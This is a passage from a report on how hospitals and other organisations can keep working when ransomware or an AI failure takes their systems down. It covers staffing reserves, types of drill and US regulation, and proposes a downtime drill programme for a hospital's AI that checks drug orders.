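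Large hospitals can be hard to replace as well. In February 2026, ransomware disabled the records of the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC), the state's only academic medical centre (TechTarget, *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack*, 2026). Two days after the attack, UMMC (2026) announced that it had closed its clinics across the state and cancelled elective procedures, but kept its hospitals and emergency departments open. Its leader, LouAnn Woodward, told Mississippi Free Press (2026) that the aim was to "quiet things down a little bit on the elective front" so that staff could attend to urgent cases. The clinics reopened after more than a week, with longer hours to work through the cancelled appointments (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

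Vermont's cancer service had a similar problem, because it was the only referral centre for a large population and the only place that could do certain genetic tests, although its neighbours could give standard chemotherapy. A useful agreement therefore lists the particular tasks a partner can take on, how many cases it can handle and for how long. The American Hospital Association (AHA) advises hospitals to coordinate with other organisations in the region and set up channels of communication before an attack. Hannah Neprash, who led the rural study, told McDill that competitors may be reluctant to do this. The partner also has to plan for its own patients, since waits became much longer at hospitals near those attacked in San Diego.

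### Idle reserves or a lower level of service

Keeping enough people for a full takeover is very expensive if they have nothing else to do. Suppose the invented team loses its AI for 14 days once every five years. If it kept three extra people always ready for the urgent cases, it would pay for 5,475 person-days over those five years and use 42 of them, so each day used would cost as much as about 130 ordinary days.

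Three people from other departments, each practising one day a month, would use 180 days over the same five years, plus the 42 days away from their usual work. This is about 4% of the time the idle reserve would use. The arrangement is a much better use of staff time as long as one day a month is enough to keep them ready and their departments can spare them. The organisation can test both conditions.

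A small permanent reserve can still be worthwhile if the people in it have something useful to do. A fourth reviewer would give the team 12 spare hours a day while the AI works. Since a case takes ten minutes longer by hand, the team could use those hours to do 72 of its 600 daily cases without the AI. It would get practice from real work and have someone to help clear a backlog.

An organisation that looks only at its own losses may decide that even this is too much. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that the WannaCry attack cost the 34 infected English hospital trusts £5.9 million in lost activity, or about £170,000 each. If such an attack came every five years and a reserve prevented the entire loss, a trust could justify spending about £35,000 a year on the reserve, roughly the cost of one nurse. But that sum leaves out the harm to patients who waited. Straw and colleagues cite reports that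 the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a British laboratory company, led to 170 incidents of harm from cancelled operations and transfusions, and one confirmed death.

Whether a lower level of service is acceptable depends on who is harmed and whether anyone can make up for it later. A company that pays refunds two weeks late can apologise and add interest, but a hospital cannot compensate in the same way for a cancer that has spread. If an organisation can make up for a delay, it may plan simply to defer the work. Otherwise, it should decide on the lowest level of service it will accept, calculate how many people that takes, and pay for them even if the reserve never pays for itself.

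In the invented example, such a plan might include four regular reviewers, four cross-trained colleagues and a written rule for deciding which 60% of cases can wait. It would also need to name a source of at least seven more people by day 15. If the organisation cannot find one, it should start refusing new work in the first days of a long outage, while customers still have time to go elsewhere.

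## Which drills show that a takeover would work?

A hospital may have a good fallback and enough people on its staffing plan but not know whether they could take over on a Saturday night. A drill can show this only if people do the work themselves, under conditions close to a real failure. US hospitals can meet most of their obligations with much less demanding exercises. There is little evidence on how much drills improve what happens in a real outage.

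### Four kinds of exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined failure. The exercise is cheap, cannot harm a patient and is good at exposing gaps in a procedure, such as two managers each thinking the other decides when to switch to paper. But nobody has to calculate a dose, and the group can only guess how long the work would take.

In a simulation, staff do the work on invented or old cases. This tests their skill, and if they can use only the printouts and copies they would have in an outage, it also tests whether they would have the information they need. Abbou and colleagues, whose hospital in Israel lost all its computers in 2021, recommend simulating a complete shutdown because staff no longer think about what they would need in one. For example, staff would have to find the consent forms, get a blood result back to the right ward, and work out how to view an X-ray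 of a broken bone with no network and no way to burn a CD.

A hospital can also switch off a real system for one unit. Staff then have real patients and deadlines, so the exercise shows whether they are fast enough. It is a weaker test of staffing because the rest of the hospital is working normally and can lend people.

An unannounced switch-off tests whoever is on duty, with whatever copy of the records exists at that moment. Oklahoma State University's *Testing and Revision Procedures*, a policy on health data, argues that a surprise test with tight restrictions better measures how a team works under the pressure of a disaster. It also recommends a desktop test every quarter, plus one structured walk-through and one joint exercise of business and computer staff each year.

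| Exercise | Information | Skill | Procedure | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Only gaps that someone thinks of | No | Yes, on paper | Estimates only | Estimates only |
| Simulation | Yes, if staff have only the fallback | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Switch-off for one unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For that unit only |
| Unannounced switch-off | Yes, including how old the copy is | Yes, for those on duty | Yes, including how it starts | Yes | Yes, if it covers the whole service |

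All four drills usually start when a screen goes blank or an organiser announces a failure, so they do not test whether anyone would notice a silent failure. To test that, organisers have to start with a system that is still running but giving wrong answers.

The choice of scenario also matters. ASPR TRACIE describes three sets of scenarios that the Greater New York Hospital Association and the US cybersecurity agency wrote for hospitals. One is for executives, who must decide about ransoms and deal with the police. Another follows patients from the emergency department to the operating theatre and then to a ward. The third is for frontline staff, whose computers start behaving strangely and who lose remote heart monitoring of their patients. A hospital that rehearses only the executives' decisions will not discover problems like the one at King's College Hospital, where staff lost track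 of patient information at a change of shift.

### What US hospitals have to do

The main US rule on protecting electronic health records, issued under a law called HIPAA, requires a hospital to have a contingency plan that covers backing up data, restoring it and operating in an emergency (eCFR, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, text current in June 2026). Testing the plan is only "addressable", so the hospital must consider whether testing is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it decides that testing is not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

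Even a hospital that tests its plan may learn little about patient care, because the rule defines emergency operation as continuing the business processes that protect the security of electronic records. A test of those processes may not show whether a nurse can give the right dose from a paper chart.

The US health department proposed a stricter version in January 2025. The Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require hospitals to test their contingency plans at least once every 12 months, document the results and revise the plans accordingly. Hospitals would also need written procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* says that the proposal would abolish the "addressable" category, with limited exceptions,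 and that the existing rule applies in the meantime.

The proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule may not be final for a long time. Higgins and Hafkey (2026) report in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has moved the date from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the rule as a "long-term action". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The EHR Association, a trade group of record-system suppliers, still gave July 2027 as the earliest date in a November blog post, *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026).

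An annual test would be a clear improvement, but the 72-hour target could mislead hospitals. A hospital with a written procedure for restoring its systems within 72 hours would still need a fallback that could last for weeks after an attack like those on Sky Lakes and Hillel Yaffe.

Medicare has a firmer requirement for exercises. Since 2019, inpatient providers have had to hold two a year, according to AAPC's *Skipping EP Testing May Land You on the Survey Citation List*. One must be a full-scale exercise with the local community or, if none is available, a functional exercise at the hospital, in which staff carry out their emergency roles. The other can take any form the hospital chooses, including a tabletop discussion. CMS (2021), the agency that runs Medicare, also encourages hospitals to take part in regional coalitions and document any exercises they hold with them.

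These exercises can cover any kind of emergency, so a hospital could apparently meet the requirement by rehearsing a flood and a bus crash. A hospital that has activated its plan in a real emergency may also skip exercises for a year, as CMS explained in pandemic guidance that has since expired. This is a reasonable way to reduce the burden on tired staff, but a real outage tests only the people on duty. A hospital that got through one in March may have a largely untested night shift in December.

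California is stricter about who takes part, requiring hospitals to hold fire and internal disaster drills at least quarterly for each shift and under varied conditions, according to the California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness*. The Australian hospital that coped with a six-day outage held its practice outages only at night, which would not have met such a standard.

### Preparing for four weeks without computers

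Official advice goes much further than the rules. In August 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued its *Sentinel Event Alert on cybersecurity in healthcare*, on keeping patients safe after a cyberattack. The alert stresses that all staff must be ready to work through a cyber emergency, and suggests that hospitals decide which services have to continue during a long outage and form a committee to plan for it.

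Hospitals should be prepared to go four weeks without technology that is critical to life and safety, according to the law firm Quarles' summary, *Joint Commission Issues Sentinel Event Alert on Cybersecurity in Health Care*. John Riggi, a cybersecurity adviser at the American Hospital Association (AHA) who helped with the Joint Commission's alert, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack* that critical systems often take three to four weeks to restore. In the AHA's *Joint Commission alert reviews cybersecurity preparedness, patient safety* (2023), he called for downtime procedures that maintain "clinical continuity", not just business continuity, for that long.

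This advice is realistic given how long recent attacks have lasted, but most drills cover far less. ASPR TRACIE recommends keeping enough paper forms for the first 48 hours, and wards in Prince Edward Island keep enough for 24 hours, both far short of four weeks.

The most specific advice about drills comes from a task force set up by AMC PSO, a Harvard-affiliated patient safety organisation, to write guidelines on losing access to electronic records. The task force recommends that all clinicians take part in a drill, that drills cover a variety of times and places, and that anyone whose usual shift never has one contact the hospital's downtime team. It also advises staff to hand over paper forms in person with a spoken explanation, and to have colleagues check their calculations. It warns of a "twilight" period during recovery, when some departments have their systems back and others do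 not. A drill that ends as soon as the computers return would miss this period.

Hospitals can also use the SAFER guides, US government checklists for the safe use of electronic records, one of which covers contingency planning. In *Resilience in Action*, slides from a workshop for hospital informatics staff, Jepsen, Dufek and Duffy take that guide to mean that hospitals should plan for both expected and unexpected outages. Each hospital needs a downtime toolkit, access to essential records, criteria for activating the plan and a procedure for recovery.

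It is unclear how many hospitals follow this advice. ASPR TRACIE's guidance states that most hospitals lack adequate plans for working safely without their major systems. This is a well-informed judgement, written by an emergency physician and reviewed by other specialists, but it is not based on a survey. The Federal Register notice cites government audits from 2016 and 2017, in which only 31% of the organisations had protected their electronic records through adequate risk analysis. Those audits are old and concern risk analysis rather than drills, but they are a reason to doubt that a written rule produces compliance.

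### Little evidence that drills work

No study appears to have compared hospital staff who had practised for downtime with similar staff who had not, and then measured their errors or speed in a real outage. The recommendations rest on experience and common sense.

Some of that experience is encouraging. The Australian hospital held regular practice outages, though these may not be the main reason it coped. Hillel Yaffe's experience is less encouraging. Abbou and colleagues write that its emergency programme covered a total computer shutdown and that such programmes involve training and simulations, yet staff still had to create their forms after the attack. The researchers do not describe what staff had practised, so the case shows only that having a programme does not guarantee that staff will be ready.

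Jepsen and colleagues report that a redesigned downtime form reduced errors, sped up documentation and improved confidence, but their slides give no figures. The change is sensible because the new form matches the printout that nurses copy from. They also propose a "resiliency index", a survey in which frontline staff and managers rate how ready their hospital is before and after improvements. This may help managers find missing forms or unclear roles, but as a measure of ability it has the same weakness as the pilots' opinions of their own flying in Gillen's study.

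Indirect evidence is somewhat stronger. According to a review cited by Gan and Gan, simulation with deliberate practice teaches specific medical skills well, so practising with paper drug charts probably has at least some effect. It is not known how large the effect is, how long it lasts or whether it would hold in the confusion of a real attack.

Hospitals could partly answer this question cheaply, because they already shut down their records systems for maintenance. A hospital with 20 wards could run a drill on ten of them, chosen at random, in the month before a planned shutdown. During the shutdown, observers would time the drug rounds on all 20 wards and count the mistakes on the charts. The difference between the two groups would be a fair estimate of the drill's effect, at least for short, expected outages.

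### A drill programme for one AI system

Without such studies, an organisation has to design its drills by reasoning from past failures. The following programme is an untested proposal for an invented hospital.

The hospital uses AI to check new drug orders for wrong doses, allergies and dangerous combinations. It receives 300 orders a day, 240 of them between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. One pharmacist is always on duty to approve the AI's results. Without the AI, a pharmacist needs six minutes to check an order, so the daytime orders would take 24 hours of work in a 12-hour shift. Two pharmacists would have no spare time, so the hospital would need three. The 60 night orders would take six hours, which one pharmacist could manage.

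| Stage | How often | What pharmacists do | Real patients involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Every three months | Talk through a new failure with nurses, IT staff and a manager | None |
| Simulation | Twice a year for each pharmacist | Check old orders with planted errors, using only the fallback | None |
| One-ward switch-off | One shift a month, day or night | Check one ward's orders without seeing the AI's answers | One ward |
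| Full switch-off | Once a year, for 72 hours | Check all orders in this way | All wards in the drill |

The hospital moves to the next stage only after passing the previous one. In the first year, it leaves intensive care and chemotherapy, where a mistake is most dangerous, out of the drills. It always leaves out drugs that a patient needs within minutes.

During both kinds of switch-off, the AI keeps running, but only a controller, a senior pharmacist who takes no other part in the drill, can see its answers. Before the pharmacy releases a drug, the controller compares the pharmacist's decision with the AI's and settles any disagreement. The AI therefore still protects patients while the pharmacists practise without it. The drill's results are based on what the pharmacists decided before any correction.

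The full switch-off runs from 8 p.m. on a Friday to 8 p.m. on Monday, covering three nights, a weekend and a working day when most of the staff on duty were not there when it began. The third day is important because the procedures at Sky Lakes had broken down by then. The first supply of forms should also have run out, so the drill shows whether anyone can replace it.

A hospital cannot practically run a four-week drill, but it can start a simulation partway through an outage. Pharmacists might begin on day ten, with patient records that are ten days old, a third of the team off sick, and orders postponed last week that are now urgent. In another simulation, they could learn at the start that the AI has been missing a dangerous drug combination since Tuesday, and have to recheck old orders while new ones keep arriving.

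If new pharmacists normally work nights without a more experienced colleague, they should do the same on some of these shifts. Those who qualified after the AI arrived may never have checked orders without it, and a drill would hide that inexperience if a veteran handled the difficult orders. If a simulation shows that a new pharmacist is not ready, the hospital should provide supervised practice before a live drill.

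The controller also adds 60 wrong orders for invented patients to the full switch-off, ten in each 12-hour shift, and removes them before anyone prepares the drugs. They should include errors that the AI normally catches and the pharmacists rarely see. The hospital might set these pass marks:

| What the controller measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from switch-off to the first order checked by hand | 15 minutes |
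| Urgent orders checked within 30 minutes | 95% |
| Planted wrong orders that pharmacists stop | 51 of 60 |
| Correct orders that pharmacists wrongly reject | No more than 5% |
| Drill decisions entered correctly in the main record | All, within 24 hours of the end |

The time limits should come from how long patients can safely wait, so another hospital might choose different ones. The drill should include enough planted orders to distinguish a good team from a weak one. Suppose a good team finds 90% of errors over the long run and a weak team finds 75%. With 20 planted orders and a pass mark of 17, the good team would pass 87% of the time and the weak team 23%. With 60 planted orders and a pass mark of 51, the good team would pass 93% of the time and the weak team about 5%.

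Ten planted orders are too few to rank shifts, but they can reveal a very bad one. A team that usually finds 90% of planted orders would find five or fewer out of ten only about once in 600 shifts. If that happens on Saturday night, the hospital should look at who was on duty and what information they had before it attributes the result to chance.

To test for silent failure, the controller can plant wrong orders on an ordinary day and make the AI mark them as safe. The hospital then measures how many of these orders the pharmacist on duty stops, and how long it takes someone to report that the AI seems faulty. The controller again uses only invented patients and removes every planted order.

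If the pharmacists fail a stage, the hospital should fix what went wrong and repeat the stage within a month or two. It should not give the AI any more of their work until they pass.

### Making drills safe without making them easy

Drills take staff away from other work, and a badly run one could hurt somebody. The annual switch-off needs two extra pharmacists for each of three day shifts and a controller around the clock, which adds up to 144 hours, or almost four weeks of one person's working time. But the Swedish county that refused a full-scale test to save resources might have discovered its shortage of server capacity in time if it had held one.

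The hospital can limit the danger by deciding beforehand when to stop the drill. The controller would give the pharmacists the AI's answers again if a major accident filled the emergency department, any urgent order had waited an hour, or the pharmacists had made two mistakes that could have seriously harmed a patient. Technicians should check before the drill that they can restore the answers within minutes. Staff also need a phrase that means a problem is real and not part of the drill. If the controller stops because the pharmacists cannot keep up, the hospital has failed the drill, but it has found this out while the AI was still available.

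People soon learn what to expect from a drill that always starts at ten on a Tuesday, so the hospital should choose the dates of the monthly drills at random and vary the ward, the cause and the errors it plants. It can take new errors from its own incident reports. The pass marks should stay the same so that managers can compare results from year to year.

Managers may also be tempted to choose a well-prepared ward, warn its staff and put the best people on duty. Random dates help only if the hospital leaves the roster unchanged, including agency staff and anyone back from long leave. The controller should come from another department or hospital, and should report each shift's results separately because a good average can hide a weak night team. The downtime team should also keep a list of pharmacists who have not yet taken part, because the same few people may miss the drill every year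 and then be on duty when the AI fails.
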